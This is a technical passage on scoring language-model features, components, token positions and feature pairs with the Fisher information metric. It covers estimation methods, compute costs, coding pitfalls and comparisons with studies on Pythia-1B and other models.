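Backward passes are more efficient for a large dictionary because the same gradient can be used for every feature. If we draw a token from p and let g be the gradient of its log probability with respect to the activation, then (gᵀd_i)² is an unbiased estimate of d_iᵀGd_i for every i. The drawn token is used only as a label for the loss, and the input text doesn't change.

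One can draw a label at every position of a text and backpropagate the summed loss once. This estimates the metric at every activation position, with all later predictions included. The backward pass adds together the gradients from different predictions, but the cross terms cancel on average because the draws are independent and each gradient averages to zero.

The drawback is that the estimate is noisy. In the three-token example, it takes about 15 draws to reduce the standard deviation of the estimate for (1, −1, 0) to 10 percent of the true value. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it takes about 6,500, because nearly all of the value comes from the two unlikely tokens, which together appear in about one draw in fifty.

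Random signs reduce this noise considerably. Each token k gets an independent random sign ξ_k, and r_k = √p_k ξ_k − p_k Σ_j √p_j ξ_j. The average of rrᵀ is exactly F, so one can backpropagate r in place of the gradient for a drawn token. With this method, the confident example takes about 70 draws, and no direction at any position takes more than 200 for the same accuracy. For an average over many thousands of positions, one draw per position may be enough with either method.

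### Keeping only the most probable tokens

Tanvir and Zhong avoid random draws by keeping the q most probable tokens at each position. They compute the gradient of each token's log probability under the full distribution, then average the outer products of these gradients, weighted by the tokens' probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. They used q = 8 when testing whether the method finds the same directions on resampled data.

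Tanvir and Zhong note that the error depends on the size of the omitted gradients as well as on the omitted probability. In the three-token example with q = 2, the estimate for (1, −1, 0) is 0.988 instead of 0.89, which is tolerable, but the estimate for raising "jug" is 0.02 instead of 0.18. The method therefore understates the importance of features that act on tokens outside the retained set, including those that could make an unlikely continuation plausible. This can happen even when the retained probability is high. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, keeping only the most likely token retains 98 percent of the probability but only about 2 percent of the value for (1, −1, 0).

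*FishBack* keeps the top 1,000 tokens for its 8-billion-parameter models and measures the logit changes relative to their average over the retained tokens. In the same example with two tokens retained, raising "jug" would then have a value of exactly zero. The loss is presumably much smaller with 1,000 tokens, and *FishBack* reports that the eigenvalues of G are stable when the number of retained tokens changes.

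Leaving out the division by the total and adding one term for the omitted tokens removes most of the problem. Without the division, the truncated sum can never exceed the true value. The probability-weighted gradients of all tokens sum to zero, so if those of the retained tokens sum to s, those of the omitted tokens sum to −s. If the omitted tokens have total probability ε, adding ssᵀ/ε treats them as a single token. This requires no further passes, and the result still can't exceed the true value. In the example with q = 2, it recovers 0.89 and 0.18 exactly because only one token is missing. With a real vocabulary, it still misses features that change the omitted tokens' probabilities relative to one another.

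There is little reason to truncate when computing forward-pass scores, because once the model has produced the logit changes, calculating the exact variance takes only a few operations per vocabulary token.

### Low-rank and factored approximations

Methods that invert G, such as steering, need its main directions. The randomized decomposition in *FishBack* multiplies G by 70 random vectors and builds an orthonormal basis Q from the results. The basis captures the main directions well because G stretches random vectors most along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The method then multiplies G by each basis vector, finds the eigenvectors of the 70 × 70 matrix QᵀGQ, and keeps the top 50.

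Whether 50 directions are enough depends on the model and the layer. *FishBack* measures this with an effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues after scaling them to sum to 1. For GPT-2 Small, with the exact G, the median effective rank was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11, so 50 directions would be too few near the output. For the 8-billion-parameter models, it was between 3 and 6. But those values were computed from only the 50 retained eigenvalues, so they couldn't have exceeded 50 and are weak evidence that the discarded directions are unimportant. A better check is to estimate the trace of G from separate random vectors and compare it with the sum of the retained eigenvalues. Discarding directions always makes feature scores too low, and a feature with a modest effect can lose nearly all of its score.

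The Lanczos method estimates the whole spectrum. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it repeatedly by the matrix, and makes each result orthogonal to the earlier ones. After k steps, this gives a k × k matrix whose eigenvalues approximate those of the original. The starting vector's overlap with each approximate eigenvector indicates how many eigenvalues lie nearby. Ji and colleagues used 32 steps per random vector on the weight matrices of every component. They found no gap in the spectrum, so the number of directions that count as important kept growing as they lowered the threshold. If the same is true of activations, any choice of rank is partly arbitrary.

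K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the Fisher matrix for a model's weights. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its full Fisher matrix would have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. For one token position, the gradient with respect to the weights is the outer product of the layer's input x and the gradient g at its output. K-FAC assumes that x and g vary independently, so it stores only the average of xxᵀ and the average of ggᵀ, with 16.8 million entries each. It approximates the layer's Fisher matrix by the Kronecker product of these averages, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. K-FAC usually ignores interactions between layers.

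If the software draws its labels from the model, the average of ggᵀ estimates G at the layer's output, averaged over the data. Existing K-FAC code can therefore supply an average metric for features with almost no extra work. This average can't replace scores for individual inputs, because the average of a_i² d_iᵀGd_i differs from the product of the separate averages of a_i² and d_iᵀGd_i if, for example, a feature is most active where the model is already certain.

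### Counting the passes

The table lists the computation needed at one token position, after one ordinary forward pass, in a model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. The passes listed cover only the layers after the activation, and the forward-pass figures are for finite differences.

| Result | Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | Step along d_i | 2 | 0 | Step size and rounding |
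| 70 active features | Step along each d_i | 140 | 0 | Step size and rounding |
| 16,384 features | Step along each d_i | 32,768 | 0 | Step size and rounding |
| Full G, and so all features | Step along each coordinate | 8,192 | 0 | Step size and rounding |
| 16,384 features | 200 random-sign draws | 0 | 200 | Noise of at most 10 percent |
| 16,384 features | Top 8 tokens | 0 | 8 | Omitted tokens |
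| 16,384 features | Rank-50 decomposition | 280 | 140 | Omitted directions |

*FishBack* estimates the compute for its decomposition at roughly 280 forward-pass equivalents, but this figure omits the 140 backward passes. A backward pass to an activation takes about as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is closer to 420.

For a single input, stepping along the active features is exact and takes little computation, since removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Forming the full G is worthwhile when there are more than 4,096 directions to score at the same position. G takes only 67 megabytes in single precision, but the 8,192 passes have to be repeated at every position. *FishBack* rules out forming G for its larger models, where it would have needed a new matrix at each of 30 steps on hundreds of prompts.

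Averages over a dataset take the least computation with sampled labels. One forward and one backward pass over a text give one sampled gradient for every position in it. Multiplying each gradient by 16,384 feature directions takes about 67 million multiplications, less than 1 percent of the number in a forward pass for one token in an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Errors in the code

Several common mistakes produce plausible numbers. Accidentally using the observed tokens as labels gives the empirical Fisher, and replacing only the final label of a text then changes the scores. Using diag(p) without subtracting ppᵀ is harder to notice. In the three-token example, it only changes 0.89 to 0.90 and 0.18 to 0.20. Raising all logits equally is a good test, because the score should be zero but this mistake makes it 0.67. Averaging the loss over a batch before squaring the gradients makes the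 scores shrink as the batch grows. If doubling q changes the scores, the truncation is too severe.

Rounding can spoil finite differences. A step of length 10⁻⁴, the size *FishBack* uses, changes each of 4,096 coordinates by only about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ if it is spread evenly. Half-precision numbers near 1 can't represent such a change, and single precision represents it only coarsely. *FishBack* reports that its finite differences are reproducible when repeated, but rounding errors repeat too, so this doesn't detect them. Checking whether the score stays the same when the step is ten times larger is more informative.

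One can test the forward and backward code against each other by checking that wᵀ(Jv) equals (Jᵀw)ᵀv for random vectors v and w. The matrix QᵀGQ should also be symmetric before one symmetrises it. If a change at one position affects predictions at earlier ones, the code has an error in token positions, because this is impossible in a model that reads from left to right.

The direction d_i can be rescaled if a_i is adjusted to compensate, but normalising the directions without adjusting the activations distorts the ranking. Replacing the original activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction changes both p and J, so the scores apply to a different prediction.

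The best overall test is to add a small multiple of a feature, measure the KL divergence, and compare it with the prediction from G. The ratio of the two should be close to 1, as it was in Picozzi's experiments, and halving the multiple should quarter the divergence. A constant ratio of 2 or ½ usually means a missing factor of ½ in the formula. The test needs high precision because very small divergences disappear in rounding error. Ji and colleagues used double precision, and with weight changes at 2.5 percent of typical size, the measured divergence matched the Fisher prediction to within 0.04 percent. The test can't reveal a poor choice of readout, since a next-token score will match the next-token divergence however much the feature matters later in the text.

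## Scoring a single feature

Removing feature i from an activation means subtracting a_i d_i. With δh = −a_i d_i, the quadratic formula gives

KL(p, p') ≈ ½ a_i² d_iᵀGd_i

The Fisher score of the feature is a_i² d_iᵀGd_i. Half of this score is the KL divergence, in nats, that the metric predicts from removing the feature. The factor d_iᵀGd_i measures how sensitive the prediction is to one unit of the feature, and a_i² accounts for how many units are present.

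The formula also covers the other common kind of ablation, which replaces the activation with its average ā_i over a dataset. This changes the activation vector by (ā_i − a_i) d_i, so the score becomes (a_i − ā_i)² d_iᵀGd_i. A sparse feature is off at most positions, so its average is close to zero and the two scores nearly agree wherever it is active. The scores can differ much more for a direction that is always active. If the activation is spread evenly between 10 and 11 and the sensitivity is constant, the score for setting it to zero is on average more than a thousand times the score for setting it to its average. Nearly all of the larger score comes from a constant offset. Setting such a direction to zero also produces activations that never occur in ordinary use, so the average is usually the better reference.

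### Why the activation belongs in the score

The table applies the score to two features in the three-token example, where "cup", "glass" and "jug" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. One feature raises "cup" relative to "glass" and is weakly active. The other raises "jug" and is more strongly active. The last column gives the exact divergence caused by removing each feature, assuming the logits respond linearly.

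| Feature | Effect of one unit on the logits | Sensitivity d_iᵀGd_i | Activation a_i | Fisher score | Predicted KL | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cup" over "glass" | (1, −1, 0) | 0.89 | 0.1 | 0.0089 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| "jug" | (0, 0, √2) | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.0225 | 0.0187 |

Per unit of activation, the "cup" feature affects the prediction about five times as much as the "jug" feature. Once we include the activations, "jug" has the larger effect, and the exact divergences give the same order.

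Leaving out the activation also makes the result depend on an arbitrary choice of units. A dictionary can store a direction ten times longer and its activation ten times smaller without changing the vector a_i d_i that the feature contributes. For the "jug" feature, this would raise the sensitivity from 0.18 to 18 and lower the activation to 0.05, while the Fisher score would still be 0.045.

Traces also depend on scale. Summing the sensitivities over a whole dictionary gives the trace of DᵀGD, the metric on feature activations, and rescaling the dictionary's directions changes this trace. The trace of G doesn't depend on the dictionary, but it depends on the units of the activation space. Doubling every coordinate, and adjusting the weights to keep the predictions the same, cuts it to a quarter. One layer can therefore have a larger trace than another simply because its activations are smaller.

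Giving every direction length 1 removes the ambiguity within a dictionary. The sensitivities are then for steps of equal Euclidean length, but the same step may be a small change for a feature with typical activations around 50 and a large one for a feature that never exceeds 0.5. Sensitivity is therefore the right quantity for planning a small intervention of a given size, but the score is needed to measure what a feature contributes to a prediction.

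### Comparison with first-order attribution

A widely used alternative multiplies the gradient of one chosen output by the activation. For an output m, such as a logit or a log probability, the attribution of feature i is a_i d_iᵀ∇m, which estimates how far m would fall if we removed the feature. The attribution can be positive or negative and is proportional to the activation, whereas the Fisher score is never negative and grows with the square of the activation.

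The two are closely related if the chosen output is the log probability of a token t. Write u = Jd_i for the effects of one unit of the feature on the logits, and ū for their average under p. The attribution is then

A_t = a_i (u_t − ū)

and the Fisher score is Σ_t p_t A_t². This is the gradient definition of Fisher information applied to one feature: the average squared attribution over all the tokens the model might have predicted, weighted by their probabilities.

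For the "cup" feature in the table, the attributions to "cup", "glass" and "jug" are 0.09, −0.11 and −0.01. For the "jug" feature they are −0.07, −0.07 and 0.64. Ranking the features only by their effect on the log probability of "cup" would put the "cup" feature slightly higher, although removing the "jug" feature changes the distribution about four times as much. Attribution to a raw logit can mislead even more, because it also counts any rise shared by all the logits.

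Attribution is the better tool for a question about a particular output, such as why the model preferred "cup" to "glass", because its sign shows which token a feature favours and the Fisher score doesn't. The Fisher score is better suited to cases where nobody has picked an output in advance, or where several continuations are equally good. The difference between the two is larger when they are averaged over a text. If a feature raises the log probability of the correct token at half of its positions and lowers it by the same amount at the other half, its average attribution is zero, but its Fisher scores can't cancel because they are never negative.

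In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) added random perturbations of several sizes to the hidden states of language models and compared the measured changes with a gradient term, a Fisher term and their sum. The gradient term alone predicted the change in loss on the actual next token practically as well as the sum did, while the Fisher term alone did much worse. The Fisher term strongly predicted the KL divergence from the original prediction once the perturbations were large enough to produce a measurable change.

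This follows from the formulas, because the change in the loss has a first-order term that the KL divergence lacks. The smaller a feature's contribution, the more this term dominates the change in the loss at a single position.

The weak results for the smallest perturbations probably come from rounding, since Mudarisov and colleagues typically ran the models in a 16-bit number format. Even a small step produces a clear signal along the directions with the largest eigenvalues of G, and there the rank correlation between predicted and measured divergence was highest for the smallest steps and generally fell as the steps grew.

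### Averaging over text

A Fisher score is computed for one feature at one position, so ranking the features in a dictionary requires averaging each feature's scores across positions. An average over every token in a dataset depends on both how often a feature is active and how much it matters when it is active.

Suppose one feature is active on 10 percent of tokens, and removing it changes the prediction there by 0.001 nats. Its average effect over all tokens is 0.0001 nats. Another feature is active on 0.01 percent of tokens, and removing it changes the prediction there by 0.5 nats. Its average effect is 0.00005 nats, half that of the first, although its effect where it is active is 500 times as large. The first might be a mild adjustment for formal prose, while the second might determine which name completes a sentence. A ranking by overall average would put the second feature below thousands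 of features that have little effect at any particular position.

Two averages are therefore worth reporting, one over all tokens and one over only the tokens where the feature is active. The first equals the second multiplied by the fraction of tokens where the feature is active. The average over all tokens gives the expected damage per token, so it suits decisions about which features to drop from a compressed model. The average over active tokens is useful for choosing which features to study, or for predicting what will happen on an input where a given feature is present.

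Both averages should be reported with the number of active tokens. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, the common feature above would be active 10,000 times and the rare one about ten times. For the rare feature, chance variation in that count alone gives the overall average a relative error of about 30 percent, and a single unusual position can dominate both averages. Reducing the error from the count to 10 percent takes about a million tokens. The score also depends on the text sampled, so a feature for legal citations would score close to zero on a collection of recipes.

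Xu used an averaged score to decide which directions of the final hidden state a model could do without. The experiment used ten base models, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, and web documents cut to 128 tokens. The directions were the singular directions of the unembedding, which are perpendicular and can be ordered by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them. For each direction, Xu averaged half the Fisher score over 512 documents, computing the score for replacing the component along that direction with its average rather than with zero. Xu then replaced the components along the lowest-scoring directions with their averages and measured the loss on 1,024 other documents, without retraining.

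When 20 percent of the directions were replaced, choosing them by the averaged score raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than choosing a random subspace of the same size. Choosing them by singular value, a standard method in compression, raised it by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than the random choice. The directions chosen by the two rankings overlapped by at most 27 percent.

Ranking by singular value did badly because it put last some directions that matter to the model's predictions. Xu sorted the directions into twenty bands by singular value and replaced the components in one band at a time. Relative to the size of the change in the logits, the predicted effect on the output distribution was 12 to 38 times as large for replacing the bottom band as for replacing a random subspace. In the two Qwen models, changes in the bottom band produced 3.5 and 4.1 times the KL divergence of random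 changes of the same length.

This is good evidence for measuring importance by the effect on the prediction, but weaker evidence for the Fisher weighting in particular. Xu also tried a method that accounts for how much the hidden states vary along each direction but weights all logits equally. With 20 percent of the directions removed, it raised the loss less than the averaged Fisher score did in nine of the ten models. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this method could use any subspace while the Fisher ranking was limited to the singular directions. In a closer comparison, both methods could use any subspace and differed only in whether they used equal or Fisher weighting. With 20 percent removed, the Fisher weighting helped in four of the seven Pythia models and in none of the three Llama and Qwen models.

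So most of the gain over singular values seems to have come from including the activations. One likely reason is that a permanent truncation has to work in every context, so it needs a metric averaged over documents. Averaging discards the metric's main advantage, which is that it adjusts to the plausible tokens at each position.

The averages also hid large differences between documents. In every model, replacing the bottom band raised the average loss more than random changes of the same length did, but the median difference across documents was between −0.13 and 0.02 nats. The tenth of documents with the largest differences accounted for 63 to 115 percent of the total. This share can exceed 100 percent because the remaining documents' differences can sum to a negative number. The average over active tokens can hide such a tail just as easily as the overall average, so it is useful to also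 report a median or a high percentile.

### Whole components in Pythia-1B

The score agrees most closely with actual removal in the Pythia-1B study by Ji and colleagues. Their output-scaling measure, which they call the gain Fisher, is the Fisher score of a component's entire output. It replaces a_i d_i with the vector the component writes at every position.

The inputs were strings of 128 nested brackets of four types. At each position where a bracket closes, the model has to predict the closing bracket that matches the most recent one still open. Ji and colleagues chose this task because an exact algorithm solves it, so they could check what each component does without relying on any metric. They first used only interventions to find the components that carry out the task. They removed components one at a time, then restored them to an ablated model until it had recovered 80 percent of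 the original logit difference between the right closing bracket and a wrong one. After further tests, they assigned 26 components to five stages, from encoding the current token to shaping the final prediction.

One of these stages tracks which brackets are open, and the team found a 24-dimensional subspace that carries this information. Removing that subspace from the outputs of the components that write to it cut accuracy on new strings from 61.4 to 14.8 percent, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it between 58.4 and 62.6 percent. The ablation effects on this task therefore reflect a mechanism that the team had confirmed by other means.

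They then followed the model over 154 training checkpoints, using six of them only to choose settings. The median correlation between the gain Fisher and the effect of zeroing a component was 0.98 across all 144 components. For changes from one checkpoint to the next, the median was 0.97.

The weight trace's correlation of 0.51 with the changes in ablation effect mostly reflects a trend common to the whole model. When Ji and colleagues paired each component's trace with the median ablation effect across all components, the correlation was still 0.50. Pairing it with the ablation effect of another component chosen at random gave 0.26. Pairing the gain Fisher with the model-wide median gave only 0.12, so its high correlation is specific to each component.

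A component's trace drifts with the rest of the model because most of what determines it lies outside the component. Changes in the component's own weights account for an estimated 21 percent of the changes in its trace, compared with 44 percent for changes in later layers and 35 percent for changes in earlier ones. The rest of the network also affects the gain Fisher, but it affects the result of an ablation in much the same way.

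These correlations compare a component with itself at different points in training, and show that when its gain Fisher rises, its ablation effect almost always rises too. But someone scoring features usually wants to rank many of them within one finished model, and the correlations don't show whether that ranking would be accurate. If the formula overstated the effect of every attention head tenfold and was accurate for every MLP layer, the correlations could still be near 1, while a ranking that mixed heads and MLP layers would be badly wrong. Rank correlations also don't test whether half the score equals the measured divergence. For removals this large it often won't, because the effect can saturate.

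At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues compared components with one another using a different quantity, the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the model's predictions constrain a component's weights. They estimated it by averaging the KL divergence over a random walk through nearby weight settings. Across the 144 components, the coefficient's rank correlation with the ablation effect was 0.64 on the bracket strings and 0.16 on brackets in natural contexts, where they had not identified the mechanism.

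The learning coefficient counts constrained directions in the weights and measures the effect of removing a head much less directly than the gain Fisher does, so this drop doesn't mean that the gain Fisher would do badly on natural text. But the gain Fisher values and the ablations behind the 0.98 all come from the bracket strings. An attention head is also a much larger unit than a feature from a sparse autoencoder. If anything, the quadratic formula should be more accurate for features, since it works better for small changes and removing a feature is usually a smaller change than removing a head.

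A component can also have a low score and still belong to a group that the model depends on. For example, removing the eight attention heads of the first layer together did far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one separately.

### Scoring token positions

The metric can also rank a prompt's tokens by how much they influence a prediction. Each token position has a whole vector instead of a single direction, so one has to summarise its block of G with one number. The usual choice is the trace, which is proportional to the average KL divergence caused by small random changes to the vector. Since the trace does not include the activation as a factor, it measures how sensitive the prediction is to changes in the vector, not how much the vector contributes to the prediction.

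Liu and colleagues built an attribution method, Fisher Scope, on this trace. They write the trace as a sum over the eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix at the final hidden state and keep only the term for the largest eigenvalue. That term depends on how strongly a change in the token's embedding moves the final hidden state along the direction to which the prediction is most sensitive. A single backward pass computes this term for every token in the prompt.

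They tested the method on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using two datasets. LAMBADA contains passages whose last word is predictable only from the wider context, and the other dataset contains German passages with English translations. For each of 1,000 test passages, they set the embeddings of the highest-ranked 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens to zero and recorded how far the log probability of the correct next token fell. A larger fall means the method had found tokens the model relied on.

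The summary score for this fall, averaged over the twelve combinations of model and dataset, was 1.35 for Fisher Scope, 1.30 for gradient times input, 1.13 for integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a blank input) and 0.28 for random tokens. Fisher Scope beat both established methods in eleven of the twelve settings, usually by 0.02 to 0.05. The exception was translation with Gemma-3 4B, where integrated gradients scored 1.34 and Fisher Scope scored 1.20.

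Liu and colleagues report statistically significant wins in ten of twelve settings, but this count uses whichever of their three methods did best in each. Temperature Scope did best in four settings. It tracks the length of the final hidden state as a measure of the model's confidence and doesn't use the Fisher matrix. Temperature Scope averaged 1.34, practically the same as Fisher Scope.

The result is still notable because Fisher Scope did slightly better than gradient times input without using the correct token, whose probability the test measures. Keeping 256 eigenvectors instead of one required 256 times as many backward passes and improved the ranking only marginally on the model tested. One eigenvector is therefore enough for ranking tokens, though the margins over simpler gradient methods are small.

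Mudarisov and colleagues used the full trace at intermediate layers to rank the token positions within a layer. They then skipped the layer's update at the lowest-ranked 5, 10, 20 or 30 percent of positions and measured how much the loss rose. They tested ten models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters on text from three public collections. For comparison, they also ranked the positions by attention, by activation size, by gradient times activation, by the trace of JᵀJ, by a diagonal approximation to the Fisher matrix, and at random.

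In plots by Mudarisov and colleagues, the Fisher trace did far better than random selection and, on average, modestly better than attention, gradient times activation, JᵀJ and the diagonal approximation. Ranking by activation size worked better at small fractions than at 30 percent. They call the Fisher trace competitive but don't claim it is the best pruning rule. Computing the trace takes much more computation than reading off attention weights. Their full set of geometric measurements on 32 sequences of 512 tokens took about 0.8 GPU-hours for a 1-billion-parameter model and about 6 for a 9-billion-parameter one.

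The comparison with JᵀJ isolates the contribution of F, because the trace of JᵀJ counts a change in every logit equally. The difference between the two is small, even though the size of the logit change was a very poor guide to the effect on the prediction in the bottom band of the unembedding. These results are compatible because a trace averages over thousands of directions at each token position. Some of those directions affect plausible tokens and others don't, and the mixture is probably similar across positions. Positions differ mainly in how strongly later layers read from them, which JᵀJ captures just as well. Scoring a single feature doesn't involve this averaging, so the weighting by F should matter more.

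Both token rankings also omit the size of the change that the pruning test makes. Skipping an update removes the vector v that the layer would have added at that position, and v can be tiny even at a very sensitive position. The corresponding Fisher score is vᵀGv, which is the gain Fisher of the layer's update at one position. The results from Pythia-1B suggest that this score would predict the damage better than the trace does, but none of the rankings in the pruning test used it.

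The case is less clear for whole embeddings. Shrinking a token's vector by a few percent has little effect on the next layer, because that layer first normalises the vector's length, whereas setting the vector to zero removes everything the token contributed. A score based on slight shrinkage could therefore greatly understate a token's importance, so averaging over random directions may be safer.

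## Scoring pairs of features

Fisher scores don't add up when several features are removed at once. Removing features i and j together subtracts a_i d_i + a_j d_j from the activation, and the quadratic formula then gives

KL(p, p') ≈ ½ a_i² d_iᵀGd_i + ½ a_j² d_jᵀGd_j + a_i a_j d_iᵀGd_j

The first two terms are the predicted effects of removing each feature alone. The third is the pair term, which has no factor of ½ because expanding the square produces the cross product twice.

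The quantity d_iᵀGd_j is the covariance, over tokens drawn from p, of the two features' effects on the logits. It is positive if the features tend to raise the same plausible tokens relative to the others, in which case removing both changes the prediction by more than the sum of the changes from removing each alone. It is negative if one feature raises tokens that the other lowers, so that their effects partly cancel.

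Suppose two features in the three-token example both favour "cup", one at the expense of "glass" and the other at the expense of "jug". The table shows the effect of removing them separately and together, assuming the logits respond linearly. In the last row, the second feature has the opposite sign.

| Features removed | Their effect on the logits (cup, glass, jug) | Predicted KL | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|
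| First | 0.1·(1, −1, 0) | 0.00445 | 0.00447 |
| Second | 0.1·(1, 0, −1) | 0.00220 | 0.00223 |
| Both | 0.1·(2, −1, −1) | 0.01125 | 0.01121 |
| First, and second reversed | 0.1·(0, −1, 1) | 0.00205 | 0.00203 |

The separate effects add up to 0.00665, and the pair term adds the remaining 0.0046. Reversing the second feature makes the pair term −0.0046, and removing both features then changes the prediction less than removing either one alone.

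Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the Fisher cosine, d_iᵀGd_j / √(d_iᵀGd_i · d_jᵀGd_j), which lies between −1 and 1. If K_i and K_j are the predicted effects of removing each feature alone and both activations are positive, the pair term is 2√(K_i K_j) times this cosine. This matters for pruning because the pair term can be much larger than the weaker feature's own effect. If the two effects are 0.01 and 0.0001 nats, the pair term can be as large as 0.002 nats, which is 20 times the weaker effect. Pair terms can also add up across many weak features. Removing a hundred features with effects of 0.0001 nats each would have a combined effect of 0.01 nats if their effects were uncorrelated, but about 0.11 nats if every pair had a cosine of 0.1.

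The pair term and the cosine measure different things. Two features that promote "cup", one in English text and one in recipes translated from French, may have a cosine near 1 but never be active together, so their pair term is zero everywhere. The cosine is more useful for comparing or grouping features by what they do, and the pair term is more useful for predicting the effect of removing them.

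### Why the overlap needs weighting

The ordinary cosine between d_i and d_j is the simplest measure of how two features are related, but it doesn't measure how similar their effects on the logits are. Later layers can map two perpendicular directions to the same logit change, and two directions can overlap mainly in a component that has no effect on the logits. Like Euclidean length, the cosine also depends on the choice of coordinates.

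Comparing the logit effects Jd_i and Jd_j fixes these problems, but it still counts every token equally. For the two "cup" features, the ordinary cosine between the logit effects is 0.50, while the Fisher cosine is 0.74. To see why, we can split the covariance of 0.46 (per unit of each feature) over pairs of tokens. Both features raise the odds of "cup" against "glass", which contributes 0.40, and of "cup" against "jug", which contributes 0.10. They have opposite effects only on the odds of "glass" against "jug". This pair contributes just −0.04 because "jug" is unlikely, which gives the pair little weight.

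The same logit effects can change from reinforcing to opposing each other when the token probabilities change. If "cup" had a probability of 0.02 and the other two had 0.49 each, the prediction would mostly be a choice between "glass" and "jug". The two features push that choice in opposite directions, so their Fisher cosine would be −0.69, while their ordinary cosine would still be 0.50.

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, use the same cosine to compare concepts in a binary classifier. They tested it on simulated data in which each activation encodes a location on either a flat or a round Earth. The known concepts were the distances to the two poles, where one normally rises as the other falls, and the hidden concept was depth. On a round Earth, going deeper shortens both distances, so the signs of the three relationships contradict one another. Over 50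 simulations of each kind, a score for such contradictions was significantly higher on the round Earth with Fisher cosines (p = 0.0054) but not with ordinary cosines (p = 0.118). This is modest support for the Fisher cosine, since two p-values on either side of a threshold don't establish that one measure works better.

Parisini and colleagues study a setting with two possible outputs, where a feature can only raise or lower the odds of one against the other. At a single input, any two features that have an effect therefore have a cosine of exactly 1 or −1. This is nearly true of a language model wherever only two tokens are plausible, so a high cosine at such a position means very little. Parisini and colleagues average the metric over inputs near the decision boundary before computing cosines. For a language model, one can likewise average the covariances and variances over many positions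 before dividing.

### Shared effects and interactions

Two features can have a large pair term without interacting inside the network. In the first table, removing the first feature changes the logits by the same amount whether or not the second is present. The pair term arises only because the KL divergence grows with the square of the change. Two features can also interact strongly and have a pair term of zero.

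Three networks each have two features with activation 1 that together add (1, −1, 0) to the logits of the three-token example. In the first, each feature supplies half of this effect. In the second, either feature alone produces all of it. In the third, both must be present to produce it.

| How the features combine | Remove one: predicted KL | Exact KL | Remove both: predicted KL | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
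| Each supplies half, (a + b)/2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Either is enough, a + b − ab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Both are needed, ab | 0.45 | 0.42 | 1.78 | 0.42 |

All three networks make the same prediction when both features are present, and removing both has the same effect in each. The metric is accurate only for the first network. In the second, which Ji and colleagues use as an example of redundancy, the derivative with respect to either feature is zero when the other is at full strength, so both scores and the pair term are zero. In the third, removing one feature eliminates the whole effect, so removing the other as well changes nothing, but the formula predicts a fourfold increase.

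One might hope to detect such cases from some more subtle pattern in the Fisher matrix. Ji and colleagues rule this out with an example that can be solved exactly. A model chooses among eight equally likely symbols, each labelled by three signs x, y and z that are either +1 or −1. Changing the strengths of two components by a and b, where 0 is the intact model and −1 is removal, shifts the logits by

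ax + by + κabz

The number κ sets how strongly the components interact. The average shift is zero, and since the three signs are independent, the average of its exponential is cosh a · cosh b · cosh(κab). The exact formula for the divergence then gives

KL = ln cosh a + ln cosh b + ln cosh(κab)

For small t, ln cosh t is close to t²/2, so the first two terms behave like a²/2 and b²/2, but the third behaves like κ²a²b²/2, which is fourth order. The Fisher matrix for a and b is the identity for every value of κ, so the pair term is zero.

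Removing either component alone produces a divergence of 0.43 nats whatever κ is, because the product ab is zero. Removing both produces 0.87 nats if κ is 0, 1.30 if it is 1, and 3.18 if it is 3, while the quadratic formula predicts 1.00 for all three. With κ = 3 and both strengths reduced by a tenth, however, the interaction adds only 0.00045 nats to a divergence of 0.00998, so someone who checked the metric with steps of that size would conclude that it was working well.

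### Pairs and groups in Pythia-1B

The example suggests measuring the interaction directly, by differentiating the logits with respect to both strengths at once. Ji and colleagues take this mixed derivative, discard any part that is a combination of the components' separate effects, and compute the variance of the rest over tokens drawn from p. They call this variance the interaction curvature, and it equals κ² in the eight-symbol model.

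The bracket-matching study measured the pair term for 43 pairs of components from the mechanism it had identified. These included all 28 pairs among the eight attention heads of the first layer. Another 43 pairs, matched for component type and distance between layers, served as controls. For each pair, the study also removed both components and computed how far the joint effect departed from the sum of the single effects. It then subtracted the departure that would occur if the logits were linear in the two components' strengths. This subtraction removes everything the pair term describes, so the experiment tests for effects beyond the pair term but doesn't test how accurate the pair term is.

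During training, interaction curvature correlated with this remaining effect at a median of 0.14 to 0.16 on three fresh batches of input, after adjusting for the Fisher matrix, the loss and the training step. The correlation for control pairs was about 0.05. Without the adjustments, the correlations for the mechanism's pairs were 0.44 to 0.56, so most of the apparent agreement came from trends that the simpler quantities already captured. The remaining correlation held up under resampling but is far too weak to predict what removing a particular pair will do.

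An identity in the same work helps explain why. For a quantity such as the difference between two logits, the interaction from removing both components equals the mixed derivative integrated over every combination of their strengths from full to zero. Interaction curvature uses the derivative only at full strength, and the derivative may be quite different at other strengths.

Ji and colleagues tracked the logit difference between the correct closing bracket and a wrong one, which was about 3.55 in the intact model at training step 32,000. Removing the eight first-layer heads one at a time reduced the difference by amounts that summed to 0.08, while removing all eight together reduced it by 2.80. By the end of training, these figures were 1.33 and 1.56, so the redundancy among the heads had largely gone.

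Pair terms cannot explain the gap at step 32,000, because they arise only for measures that are quadratic in the logit changes, such as the KL divergence. If the network responded linearly, the heads' effects on a logit difference would add, however much the heads overlapped. The gap must therefore come from later layers responding differently when several heads are missing.

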